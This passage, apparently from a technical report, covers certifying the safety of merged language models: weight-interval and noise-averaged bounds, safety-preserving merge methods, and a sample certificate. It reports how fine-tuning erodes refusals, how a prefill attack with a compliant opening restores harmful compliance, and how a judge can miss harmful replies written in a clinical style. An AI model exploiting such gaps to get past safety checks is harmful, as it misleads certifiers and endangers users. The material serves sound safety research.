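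*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural network controllers, states that such relaxations are exact at linear layers and lose precision only at nonlinear operations. This holds when the input varies and the weights are fixed. Merge paths are harder to verify because every layer after the first multiplies changing weights by changing activations, so even linear layers lose precision.

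Software for these bounds already exists. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) presents a general tool that handles transformers, and uses it to train a network with a provably flat loss landscape, meaning that the loss is guaranteed to change little under small changes to the weights. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how a current verifier tightens loose bounds by adjusting the lines to get the best bound, splitting the ranges of nonlinear operations, and adding constraints.

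### Growing a safe region around one model

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start from a single model and ask how far its weights may move. The region T defined at the start, in which the average score for some unwanted behaviour never exceeds δ, is what they call a locally invariant domain. A domain that holds only the original model leaves no room for an update, so they look for the largest one. Searching over every connected shape is intractable. They therefore restrict the search to simple shapes, in practice boxes, and maximise

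size of the box + λ (δ − worst-case score)

The worst-case score is the limit from interval bound propagation, averaged over a sample of inputs. The number λ sets the penalty for exceeding δ. The program alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting λ, which should rise while the box breaks the limit and fall when there is slack. (The update rules printed in the paper have both signs reversed.)

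Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search can't use it to guide small adjustments. The search instead uses the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer, while the final certificate uses accuracy itself.

In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but boxes from early in the search left the most room for learning a second task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search widens the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output and keeps the weights that strongly affect it nearly fixed. They therefore save boxes during the search and choose among them later.

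Once there is a box, it is easy to make an update safe by moving any weight outside its interval to the nearest end. For example, if a box around pump A has w₁ from 1.9 to 2.1 and w₂ from 0.47 to 0.55, the output is at most 2.1 × 0.55 = 1.155 times the prescribed rate. Proposed weights of (1.7, 0.6) would become (1.9, 0.55). The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the proposal. To protect several earlier tasks, the new weights must lie in all of their boxes.

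### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a complete network only for MNIST digits. The network had two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, and it learned five pairs of digits one after another. In the hardest setting, where it had to tell all the digits apart without knowing which pair they came from, it was about as accurate as standard methods that offer no guarantee. For two tasks, the whole process took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the region, while ordinary training took 16 seconds.

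In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a ResNet18 image network was first trained on one task, and then only its last part was updated. The paper's main text describes this part as the final linear layer, but the appendix describes it as a small multilayer classifier. The other weights stayed fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes to them.

The experiments with language models also left those models unchanged. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, from several language models. They trained one linear layer on these frozen embeddings to recognise hate speech in a dataset called Jigsaw, and computed a region for that layer. They then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. It kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on Jigsaw, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new data. A similar experiment moved a sentiment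 classifier from English to other languages, again with useful guarantees. The paper presents the results as guarantees for "real-world LLM-based NLP pipelines". That description is fair for a classifier at the end of a pipeline, but the experiments give no evidence about merging the weights of the language model itself. When only the last layer varies, testing the endpoints would already show much of what happens along a straight path, though not in the rest of the box.

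### Using a safe region for a merge

The method also applies to merging, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not try it. The hospital's supplier could compute a box around the chat model A in which refusals hold, then move each weight of the medical model B to the nearest value in the box to get a model B′. A box contains the straight line between any two of its points, so every merge of A and B′ would have the guarantee, as would merges that use a different α for each layer. A connected region would not be enough, because the straight line between two of its points can leave the region, as it does with the pump's curve of correct settings.

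However, B′ may have lost what made B worth merging. In the pump's box, B's weights change from (0.5, 2) to (1.9, 0.55), which is hardly different from A. It would be better to keep the weights inside the box during medical fine-tuning, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did when they trained on new tasks. Training can then search for medical skill in the directions where the box still lets the weights change.

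A merge also has an advantage over an ordinary update because the direction of the weight change is known. On the digits, accuracy on a second task was 20% inside an ordinary box. It rose to 73% when a little data from that task helped choose which 82.5% of the weights to hold fixed. Without such data, the best result was 39%. For a merge, the difference between B and A gives the direction exactly, so the certifier could widen the box only along the weights that differ.

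### Fix the region before drawing the sample

To extend the guarantee from the sampled inputs to the whole population, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a safety margin. If scores run from 0 to 1, N is the number of inputs and β the accepted error probability, the worst-case average on the sample must be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With a 2% limit and β = 5%, 3,745 prompts are needed even if every one passes. A more general formula, based only on the variance of the scores, could require 12,500. If the score is always 0 or 1, the exact binomial limit requires only 149. A prompt counts as a pass only if the bounds prove that every model in the region handles it safely, so 149 passes with no failures would certify the entire region, with no correction for the number of models in it.

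All of these formulas require the certifier to fix the region before drawing the prompts. The search for a large box uses the sample to decide where to stop expanding it, so the box is fitted to those inputs and may do worse on others. In the extreme case of a single test input, as the paper points out, the region could be very large and the guarantee trivial. The paper describes the sample as held out from training, but its algorithm for a sequence of tasks computes each region from the training data, which the correction does not cover. A careful certifier would use one set of prompts to shape the box and another to certify it.

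Choosing prompts is easier for the plain path from A to B, because the two files determine the region. The certifier needs only prompts that influenced neither model. But if the supplier sees a failure and shortens the range from 0.4 to 0.3, the new range depends on the test results, so it needs new prompts unless the supplier planned for such a change in advance, as in Learn then Test.

### Earlier bounds over weights

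*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) works in the opposite direction. Its method, InterContiNet, starts with a large box of weights and shrinks it until interval bounds guarantee a chosen share of the current accuracy everywhere in the box. Later training must keep the weights inside this box. In one example, a network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task and the chosen share was 95%, so its accuracy on that task could never fall below about 90.5%.

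Accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% even with the share set at only 5%, so a guarantee can lie far below actual performance. The guarantee also covers only the training examples. InterContiNet excludes batch normalisation because nobody can predict how the stored statistics will change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the method unstable and note that its published learning rates range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. In a successor, *HINT* (2024), a second network generates the intervals. The same researchers consider HINT not strictly sound, because nothing firmly limits how the second network's weights change.

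Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the margin between two answers by a formula. If each weight in one layer changes by at most ε, the margin changes by at most the product of these numbers:

- ε
- the total size of the activations entering that layer
- for each later layer except the last, the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit
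- the total absolute difference between the two answers' weights in the last layer

Another theorem adds up such terms when every layer changes. For a merge, the certifier would centre the box on the midpoint between A and B and set ε to half the largest difference in each layer. If every layer but the last has a largest sum of 10, a change in the first layer can grow tenfold at each step. Tsai and colleagues therefore say that only small weight changes are practical. They tested the approach on a four-layer network for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

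### An average over noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use random noise in place of a box. Before the model answers, they add a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p be the share of safe answers from noisy copies of A. For any model at distance d from A, noisy copies of that model give safe answers at least

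Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

of the time. Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and d is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The theorem comes from earlier work on noisy inputs. It holds for networks of any depth, because the noise blurs every sharp edge in the model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues report that for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, noisy copies with σ = 0.003 are safe on at least 90% of AdvBench requests. Starting from 90%, the guarantee stays above 50% up to a distance of 0.0038. If fine-tuning moved each weight by 0.001, B would be about 84 away from A, so the guarantee would cover less than a ten-thousandth of the path.

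The theorem is more useful when combined with a sweep, because it supplies the limit the sweep lacks on how fast the compliance rate can change. Suppose the highest acceptable rate is 2% and every tested model is below 1%. By the theorem, the rate can rise from 1% to 2% only over a distance of at least 0.27σ, so neighbouring tests may be 0.54σ apart. Covering the range from α = 0 to 0.4 would then take about 20,000 models. With 299 prompts for each and a fresh draw of noise for every reply, the supplier would need about six million replies, with no compliance in any of them. That is a lot of testing, but it is finite for a model of this size. The larger problem is that the noisy copies would have to comply with fewer than 1% of requests, and 90% safety is far from that. Less noise would probably make them safer, but the sweep would then require more models.

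The guarantee covers the average over noisy copies, so the supplier would have to add new noise for each request. If it shipped one noisy copy instead, it would be in the same position as a developer with one random draw of DARE. Chen and colleagues give a theorem for a single copy, but it requires a limit on how fast the noise-free model's score changes with its weights, and nobody knows that limit. They also searched for the worst direction from a model's weights and found that even a small step along it destroyed the model's capabilities. The average over noisy copies can therefore be good even when some individual models nearby are terrible.

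At the same p, doubling σ doubles the distance that the guarantee covers. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights during training, and the model tolerated noise better afterwards. Training parent models this way might make their merges easier to certify.

### Why depth makes intervals loose

The overestimate grows when copies of the infusion pump are connected in series. With five pumps, or ten layers, the true maximum on the path is 1.5625⁵, about 9.3, but a single box gives a bound of 4⁵ = 1,024. The errors multiply because the box calculation treats each layer's incoming intervals as independent of that layer's weights.

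Interval bounds are looser when weights have mixed signs. In the 100-unit-wide network used earlier to estimate curvature, they can lose all the cancellation between positive and negative terms. To guarantee an output interval no wider than 1, a certifier would have to cut the path into about 40 pieces if the network has four layers, and about 800,000 if it has eight. Each piece needs a separate calculation for every prompt.

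According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the search for a safe region keeps intervals in the early layers narrow because they pass through all the later layers and so widen the output most. In a deep enough network, this effectively freezes the early layers, and only the last layers can change.

Developers can train networks to suit the method. Gowal and colleagues included the interval limits in the training loss, and on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, they reduced the proven worst-case error rate from the previous best of 78% to 68%. Their largest verified model, for downscaled ImageNet photographs, had a proven worst-case error rate of 93.87% at a change of 1/255, where guessing would give 99.9%. These results concern changes to the input, but they suggest that a supplier should plan for verification when training the parent models, since ordinary training gives no reason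 to expect tight limits.

Some of the looseness is unavoidable. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) constructed a set of three points on a line, each with a range around it. For any relu network, whatever its shape, interval arithmetic fails to prove correct classification on at least one interval strictly inside these ranges. Some networks with one hidden layer do classify all those intervals correctly, so the limitation is in the proof method. Mirman et al. also showed that if nine or more points lie 2 apart with alternating labels, interval arithmetic cannot prove that a network with one hidden layer is correct everywhere within 0.5 of each point.

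These theorems are about input intervals, but the difficulty carries over to weights, because a first layer that multiplies the constant 1 by a weight passes that weight on as an input. However, they don't rule out a certificate for a path. The theorems require proofs for many whole intervals, whereas a certifier can divide the path as finely as necessary. If every model on the path satisfies the property by some margin, a fine enough division will prove it for any given prompt, though the number of pieces is the obstacle in practice.

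### The largest networks so far

As of October 2026, the largest network with published interval bounds over all its weights appears to be the AlexNet image classifier in Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments. Even the original AlexNet had only about 60 million weights, less than 1% of a seven-billion-weight language model. Larger networks appear only with most of their weights frozen or with a guarantee that averages over noise:

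| Work | Models covered | Largest case |
|---|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues | Every model in a box | AlexNet, all weights |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Every model in a box | Linear layer on frozen language-model embeddings |
| Tsai and colleagues | Every model in a box | CIFAR-10 convolutional network |
| Chen and colleagues | Every model within a distance, averaged over noise | Qwen2.5-7B, all weights |

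Interval bounds over weights are still in use. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (October 2026) applies them to every model that training could produce if someone changed a few training examples. It caps the resulting range at the largest possible loss, so a very loose bound is still valid but uninformative.

Some work on merging uses the word "certified" for other kinds of guarantees. *TwistedMerge* (2026) certifies diagnostics of whether several models fit together consistently. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) bounds how much worse a merged model can do on new data than on a small training set, which is possible because only a few mixing coefficients are learned. Neither paper proves safety for every α.

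### Writing "harmless" as a formula

A better method for computing bounds would still require a property to bound. Gowal and colleagues use linear inequalities between a network's outputs, for example that the score for "nine" is higher than the score for any other digit. The harmlessness of a reply is harder to express this way because it depends on the whole text, who is asking and what that person could do with it, for example when a nurse asks about paracetamol.

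In some narrow cases, the formula for a property is easy to write and only bounding its value is hard. Suppose developers train a model to refuse with one fixed sentence of 20 tokens. The probability of that sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, which is an ordinary function of the weights. If every token has a probability of at least 99.9%, the model refuses with this sentence at least 98% of the time and can comply at most 2% of the time. A certifier could write this formula today for any list of harmful requests, but could not compute useful bounds on its value along a path between two seven-billion-weight models.

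Chen and colleagues' noise-based method needs only a judge that marks each reply as safe or unsafe, which could be a person reading the replies. The certificate would then cover whatever the judge accepts, including replies it wrongly marks as safe. Interval bounds can't use a human judge. If the judge is another network, the intervals have to pass through its layers too. They also have to allow for every text the merged model might write, since a small change in a word's score can change which word the model picks and everything after it.

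When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples for ten steps, it quickly learned to begin its replies with "Sure, here is", and its safety collapsed. A simple formula that bounds only the first few words could rule out this opening, but a model could satisfy it and still comply with harmful requests after a different opening.

Both difficulties are manageable for a content filter built as a small classifier on frozen embeddings, much like the one in the hate-speech experiment. The supplier could put such a filter in front of its medical model and certify every version of the filter within a box. The certificate would give the filter's accuracy in recognising harmful requests from a defined population, but the merged model behind it would still need its own tests.

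## Merging methods that try to preserve safety

If every merge in the supplier's sweep that has enough medical knowledge also complies with too many harmful requests, the supplier can try another way of combining the models. Five methods published since late 2024 are designed to preserve a model's refusals while it gains new skills. In their developers' tests, they often undo much of the damage from fine-tuning with little loss of skill. But the evidence consists of test results for selected models, many of which would still fail a 2% limit. The tests used open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most nine billion weights, so the results may not apply to newer or larger ones.

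### Merging a fine-tune back into its predecessor

The simplest method is the hospital's merge, with the aligned chat model as A and its fine-tune as B. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned each model on four tasks (reasoning, medical questions, coding and using software tools), three times per task, and merged each fine-tuned model with its original at nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. An automatic classifier then judged replies to the 520 AdvBench requests and to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories.

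The largest improvement was for Llama 3 on the medical task:

| Model | Similarity to doctors' answers | AdvBench compliance | HEx-PHI compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.524 | 0.00% | 1.22% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.571 | 30.06% | 38.85% |
| Linear merge | 0.574 | 0.32% | 4.06% |
| SLERP merge | 0.579 | 5.76% | 24.26% |
| DARE merge | 0.576 | 5.61% | 23.41% |

Across all models and tasks, linear merging lowered the compliance rate in 21 of 24 comparisons with the fine-tuned model. One rate stayed the same and two rose, including Qwen's rate on HEx-PHI after tool training, which went from 8.08% to 9.39%. The merged model also scored higher than the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning task in nine of twelve cases, and only slightly lower in the other three. But the medical score is weak evidence of usefulness, because a reply can resemble a doctor's answer and still give the wrong dose.

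The gap between linear merging and SLERP in the table is surprising, since the two nearly coincide for a light fine-tune. DARE also gives the same weights as linear merging on average. The gap is probably there because Farn and colleagues chose α separately for each method, based on task score. If so, a tiny gain in the medical score came with about six times as much compliance on HEx-PHI.

Choosing α by task performance helps a certifier because the merges weren't selected for good safety results. However, all four linear merges of Llama 3 complied with more than 2% of HEx-PHI requests, and the tests included no attack prompts.

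### Merging only some of the layers

SafeMERGE, from Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, leaves some layers of the fine-tune alone and merges the rest with a safer model. It works with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains only an adapter. The steps are:

1. Train one adapter on the task and another on harmful requests with safe answers. The second adapter can serve for many tasks.
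2. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. The difference V stands for what alignment changed.
3. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which projects an update onto the directions in V, and find the cosine ρ between the task update Δ and CΔ.
4. If ρ is below a threshold, typically about 0.7, replace the task update with a mixture of 70% to 80% task adapter and 20% to 30% safe adapter.

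Suppose a layer has two weights and alignment increased only the first. C then keeps the first entry of an update, up to scale, and sets the second to zero. An update of (4, 3) has ρ = 0.8 and stays as it is, while (3, 4) has ρ = 0.6 and gets merged. But (−4, 3) also has ρ = 0.8, although it decreases the weight that alignment increased. Reversing an update reverses CΔ too, so the cosine stays the same. Djuhera and colleagues describe the test as catching updates opposed to the safety direction, but the formula can't distinguish those from updates along it.

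The method still worked well in the experiments. This table shows the results after fine-tuning on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The last four columns give the share of replies that a classifier flagged as unsafe on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Accuracy, fine-tuned / SafeMERGE | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety examples in the training data | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
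| Llama 2 7B | 72.6% / 72.2% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8% / 79.0% | 11.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 79.6% / 80.3% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.8% / 79.5% | 14.2% | 20.2% | 13.1% | 11.1% |

Accuracy barely changed, and three of the four merges were safer than the original chat model, presumably because the safe adapter added new safety training. None came close to a 2% limit.

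The choice of layers matters. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by the distance between weights instead of by cosine similarity, Llama 3.1's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 42.1%, and the share of its replies that were unsafe rose from 8.8% to 17.4%. A stricter control would merge the same number of layers chosen at random.

They also report better results than the method of Farn and colleagues. However, their version of that method, as printed, adds half of the chat model's weights to the fine-tuned model's full weights, so the coefficients sum to 1.5, unlike in the interpolation Farn and colleagues tested.

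### Adding alignment to a domain expert

Some medical models come straight from a base model and may never have had safety training. For these, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, propose MergeAlign, which adds the full task vectors of the expert and a chat model to the base. They applied it to medical and financial experts built on Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the chat model. The safety tests were 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails and 659 from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies. Both merges were about as safe as the chat model and lost little of the experts' knowledge. On medicine, merging also did better than safety-training the expert directly with ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies:

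| Medical model | Average on medical benchmarks | Safe replies, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, adapter only | 59.75 | 81.46% |
| ORPO, adapter only, more informative safety data | 60.29 | 86.13% |
| ORPO, all weights | 58.58 | 89.55% |
| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 99.67% |

The comparison favours merging because the chat model had already received extensive safety training from its developer, while ORPO had only public data. Still, a supplier with access to a good chat model can benefit from that training. About 10 of the 3,021 replies were unsafe. If the prompts were a random sample and the judge made no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe replies for this one model would be about 0.56%.

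The method failed on a mathematics expert model from the Qwen 2.5 family, which lost both safety and mathematical skill. A coding expert from the same family became safer and coded almost as well as before. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

MergeAlign doesn't suit the hospital's models because the supplier made B from the chat model, so B already contains the alignment vector. MergeAlign would add it again, and adding it twice badly damaged instruction-following in the sweep by Hu and colleagues.

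### Penalising movement in sensitive directions

AlignMerge, the method whose borderline replies came up earlier, turns merging into an optimisation problem. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, start from an instruction-tuned model and look for the weight change δ that minimises the sum of three terms:

- the distance from the experts' own weight changes, with more weight on directions that strongly affect the model's predictions
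- a penalty on movement in the directions to which replies on safety prompts are most sensitive
- a penalty that applies only if an alignment score falls below a chosen level, such as 95% of the starting model's score

Consider one sensitive direction in which an expert has moved by Δ, and leave out the third term. The sum is then g(δ − Δ)² + hδ², where g is the weight on staying close to the expert and h the weight on staying put. It is smallest at

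δ = gΔ / (g + h)

With g = 1 and h = 4, the merge keeps a fifth of the expert's change in this direction. When h = 0, it keeps the whole change. Some of the change remains however large h is, so the penalty reduces unsafe changes but does not rule them out.

The alignment score, called AQI, measures how cleanly a model's internal activity separates safe examples from unsafe ones. For Llama 3 8B, Roy and colleagues merged the instruction-tuned model with a safety-trained model and task experts:

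| Model | Toxic replies | Instruction-following score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 18.4% | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained | 6.1% | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Better expert | 24.1% | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8% | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 82.0 | 79.6 |

Removing the penalty on sensitive directions raised the toxic share to 14.7%, and removing the one on the alignment score raised it to 13.9%, so both contribute. In four other model families, the average share was 8.9%, against 23.4% for plain averaging. (The paper also compares a baseline called MergeAlign, but it describes a different method, one that tunes the merging coefficients on synthetic safety data.)

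The paper's abstract says that AlignMerge matches or exceeds the best expert, but in this table it scores about a point lower on instruction-following and reasoning. The conclusion calls alignment a "hard geometric invariant", but the merge can fall below the chosen alignment level if that improves the other terms enough. The paper reports that this happened in 3.2% of cases for Llama 3.

### Repairing the model after fine-tuning

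Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, don't merge anything. They take one fine-tuned model and change its weights so that harmful text becomes less likely while the loss on ordinary tasks rises by at most about 0.1. The change is approximately

H⁻¹ g

where g is the direction that raises the loss on harmful text fastest and H is the curvature of the loss on ordinary tasks. Dividing by the curvature makes the change small wherever ordinary tasks are sensitive.

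For example, two weights might affect the harmful loss equally but have ordinary-task curvatures of 9 and 1. Changing both by 0.5 raises the harmful loss by 1 and the ordinary loss by ½(9 × 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.25. The method instead changes them in the ratio 1 to 9, so a change of (0.1, 0.9) raises the harmful loss by the same amount but the ordinary loss by only 0.45. For a real model, H is far too large to compute, so Bach and colleagues approximate it and change only the LoRA weights.

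They fine-tuned three chat models on 15,000 general instructions and tested them on 382 AdvBench requests:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Restored | Task loss, fine-tuned / restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 1.1 / 1.3 |

Much of this safety disappeared under a simple attack. When the attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant reply, the restored Llama 3.1 model complied with 63.0% of the requests, compared with 78.4% for the plain fine-tune and 47.4% for the original model.

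Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour largely intact and only moves it to less influential weights. Their main evidence is that losses on harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 in six models. But the correlation would be 1 if fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, which would make all the harmful replies more likely. High correlations therefore don't show that safety behaviour is intact, though the repair can work even if this explanation is wrong.

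The supplier could apply the method to B before merging, or to a finished merge. Repairing B changes every merge between A and B, so the supplier would have to run the sweep again.

### Mixing the training data instead

A developer who has the training data can combine it and train one model instead of merging. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B separately on each of five kinds of preference data, then merged the five resulting versions of each model with thirteen methods, including their own, RESM. RESM gives less weight to changes that look like noise and keeps more detail in some layers than in others. For comparison, they trained single models on three mixtures of all the data.

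Only four of the thirteen merging methods beat the best mixture on Llama 3, and only four on Mistral. RESM did best on both. On Llama 3, its average gain over the original model was 14.97%, compared with 10.16% for the best mixture and 7.39% for plain weight averaging.

The overall score conceals a difference that matters for a certificate. Harmlessness here is the average of Salad-Bench, a safety test, and OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals. Higher is better on both:

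| Model | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 91.16 | 26.97 |
| Llama 3, best mixture | 92.10 | 50.11 |
| Llama 3, RESM merge | 89.92 | 69.27 |
| Mistral, original | 78.07 | 74.68 |
| Mistral, best mixture | 81.85 | 75.28 |
| Mistral, RESM merge | 84.25 | 80.25 |

On Llama 3, the merge's advantage is that it refuses fewer requests unnecessarily. Its safety score is lower than those of both the mixture and the original model. On Mistral, the merge is better on both tests. Neither route is reliably safer, so a supplier that has the data should try both. In the SafeMERGE table, merging gave lower rates than adding safety examples to the training data for all four models, but the merge was tuned partly on the same test.

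### Chosen merges and the scores that chose them

None of these methods limits how unsafe a model can be at an untested setting. Farn and colleagues measured nine values of α on each path, which could support a safety claim about those values. The other results concern individual models. Moving a model into a region proved safe would support a claim about a whole range of settings, but no one has yet proved such a region for a full language model.

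In Llama 2, SafeMERGE compares 64 values of ρ with a threshold. If the two adapters and their mixing proportions stay fixed, moving the threshold from 0 to 1 therefore gives at most 65 different models. A supplier could cover every threshold by testing all of these models, without any assumption about the gaps between tested values. For a 2% limit, each model would have to answer 355 prompts without a failure.

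A certifier also has to know which safety scores were used to choose the merge. Testing on new prompts can show that a merge scored well by luck, but it doesn't correct errors in how the replies are scored. Suppose merge X complies with 4% of harmful requests and the judge detects every case. Merge Y complies with 6%, but in a clinical style that the judge detects only half the time, so its measured rate is 3%. A method that minimises the measured rate picks Y, and Y would still score better on new prompts graded by the same judge. The certifier therefore also needs a different measure, such as having people read the replies.

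AlignMerge's toxicity results are better evidence than its high AQI, because the optimisation used AQI directly. Djuhera and colleagues picked the safe adapter with the lowest rates of unsafe replies and tuned the threshold and mixing proportions on DirectHarm, then reported results on the same tests. They also checked the replies with a second classifier, which helps catch the judge's mistakes but doesn't correct for selecting and testing on the same prompts.

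### Simpler choices

If all the failing settings lie at one end of the slider, the supplier can narrow the range and may not need a special merging method. At the earlier spacing of 0.05, covering α from 0 to 0.2 takes five test points, compared with nine for 0 to 0.4. Testing the narrower range still requires fresh prompts and a justified limit on how fast the compliance rate changes. Narrowing is the right choice when users need a continuous setting and the remaining range still provides enough medical skill.

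An adjustable interpolation coefficient α is usually unnecessary, and a single fixed value is the better default. The ordinary test of a single model is then enough, including for a model merged with SafeMERGE or AlignMerge.

Safety training after the merge makes sense when no α gives a model that is both useful and safe. It needs data, computing power and some expertise, and the ORPO results suggest that a modest amount of training may not be enough. The trained model no longer lies on the path between A and B, so the supplier has to test its safety and medical skill from scratch. The approach is impractical for a slider, because every setting would need its own training.

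If A and B both pass their tests but merges of the two fail, the supplier can keep the models separate and use a router, a small program that sends medical questions to B and everything else to A. Users would then interact only with tested weights. If B is a LoRA fine-tune of A, storing both takes about 1% more space than storing A alone.

The endpoint tests still don't determine the combined system's compliance rate. If A and B each comply with 2% of harmful requests, but with different ones, a system whose router always picked the wrong model would comply with 4%. The supplier should therefore test the complete system, including conversations in which one model continues from the other's replies. Keeping the models separate doesn't help if B itself exceeds the limit, as the medical fine-tune of Llama 3 did.

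## What a certificate must record and when a merge needs a new one

After testing a merge, the supplier can write the certificate, which has to identify the tested model exactly because anyone with the parents' files can make a slightly different one in minutes. Changing the weights, or how the software runs them, puts a product outside the certificate until someone tests the new version or proves the change is harmless. Legal rules on modified models use other criteria. The European Commission mainly looks at how much computation a modification used, and a merge uses almost none.

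### Identifying the model

A certificate should give the cryptographic hashes of both parents and of the merged file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. It is more reliable than a model's name, since developers sometimes replace files without changing the name. The merged file needs its own hash because the same parents can produce different weights. Another version of the merging tool may round differently, and DARE deletes different entries with each random seed. A product with a slider builds its models on demand, so its certificate should instead give the hashes of the parents and the merging code.

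A hash is stricter than safety requires. In the temperature alarm, swapping the two hidden units changes the file but not the output. A supplier could extend the certificate to such a file by proving that the two networks are equivalent.

Some of a model's behaviour depends on things other than its weights. One is the chat template, the format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. If A and B have different templates, the supplier must choose one and test with it. The system prompt can matter even more, as it did for the early Mistral model that Peng and colleagues tested, so a hospital that rewrites the prompt needs new tests even if the weights stay the same.

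### A sample certificate

This is how a certificate for the hospital's merge might look at a single fixed α. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model complies with at most 2% of requests from population P |
| Error probability | At most 5% |
| Parent A | Chat model, version 2.1, hash 9f3c… |
| Parent B | Medical fine-tune of A, hash 41d7… |
| Merge | Linear, α = 0.3 for every weight; configuration file attached |
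| Certified file | 16-bit weights, hash c80e… |
| Text format | A's tokeniser and chat template, hashes attached |
| System prompt | Hospital prompt, version 3, full text attached |
| Reply settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 1,000 tokens, no outside tools |
| Population P | 20,000 single-message English requests for help in harming a patient, list attached |
| Test | 500 requests drawn at random from P after α was fixed, one reply to each |
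| Pass rule, set in advance | At most four compliances |
| Grading | Two people read every reply; it counts as a compliance if either says so |
| Result | One compliance |
| Earlier attempts | None |
| Not covered | Other values of α; quantised, fine-tuned or re-merged versions; other languages; long conversations; repeated attempts; wording adapted to this model; other kinds of harm; the accuracy of medical advice |

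The pass rule comes from the exact binomial limit. A model with a 2% compliance rate would comply with four or fewer of 500 requests only 2.8% of the time, so the test meets the stated 5%, provided the two readers miss no compliances.

The certificate must list earlier attempts because a supplier could otherwise test one merge after another until one passes by chance, and report only that test.

A certificate for the whole range from 0 to 0.4 would also need to list the tested values of α, the assumed limit on how fast the compliance rate can change, and the justification for that limit. A reader who doubts the justification could still rely on the results for the tested values.

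### Quantising the merge

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, usually so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. One simple 4-bit scheme divides the weights into blocks and rounds each weight to one of 15 evenly spaced values from −m to m, where m is the largest absolute value in the block. If m is 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart.

Suppose one weight is 0.20 in A and 0.60 in B, and another is 0.40 in A and 0.20 in B. At α = 0.3 they are 0.32 and 0.34, and quantisation rounds both to 0.3. On the path from A to B, the first weight is 0.3 only at α = 0.25, and the second only at α = 0.5. No single α produces the quantised model, so even a certificate for the entire path would not cover it.

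Rounding can also change a weight more than fine-tuning did. In a block whose largest weight is 0.07, the permitted values are 0.01 apart, so rounding moves a weight by up to 0.005. A weight that fine-tuning changed by 0.002, a large change for the models on which DARE worked, has about a one in five chance of rounding to different values in A and B. If the supplier quantised every setting of its slider, about four fifths of such weights would never change, and the rest would jump by 0.01 at some point between A and B. A limit on how fast behaviour changes along the original path would not apply to the quantised slider.

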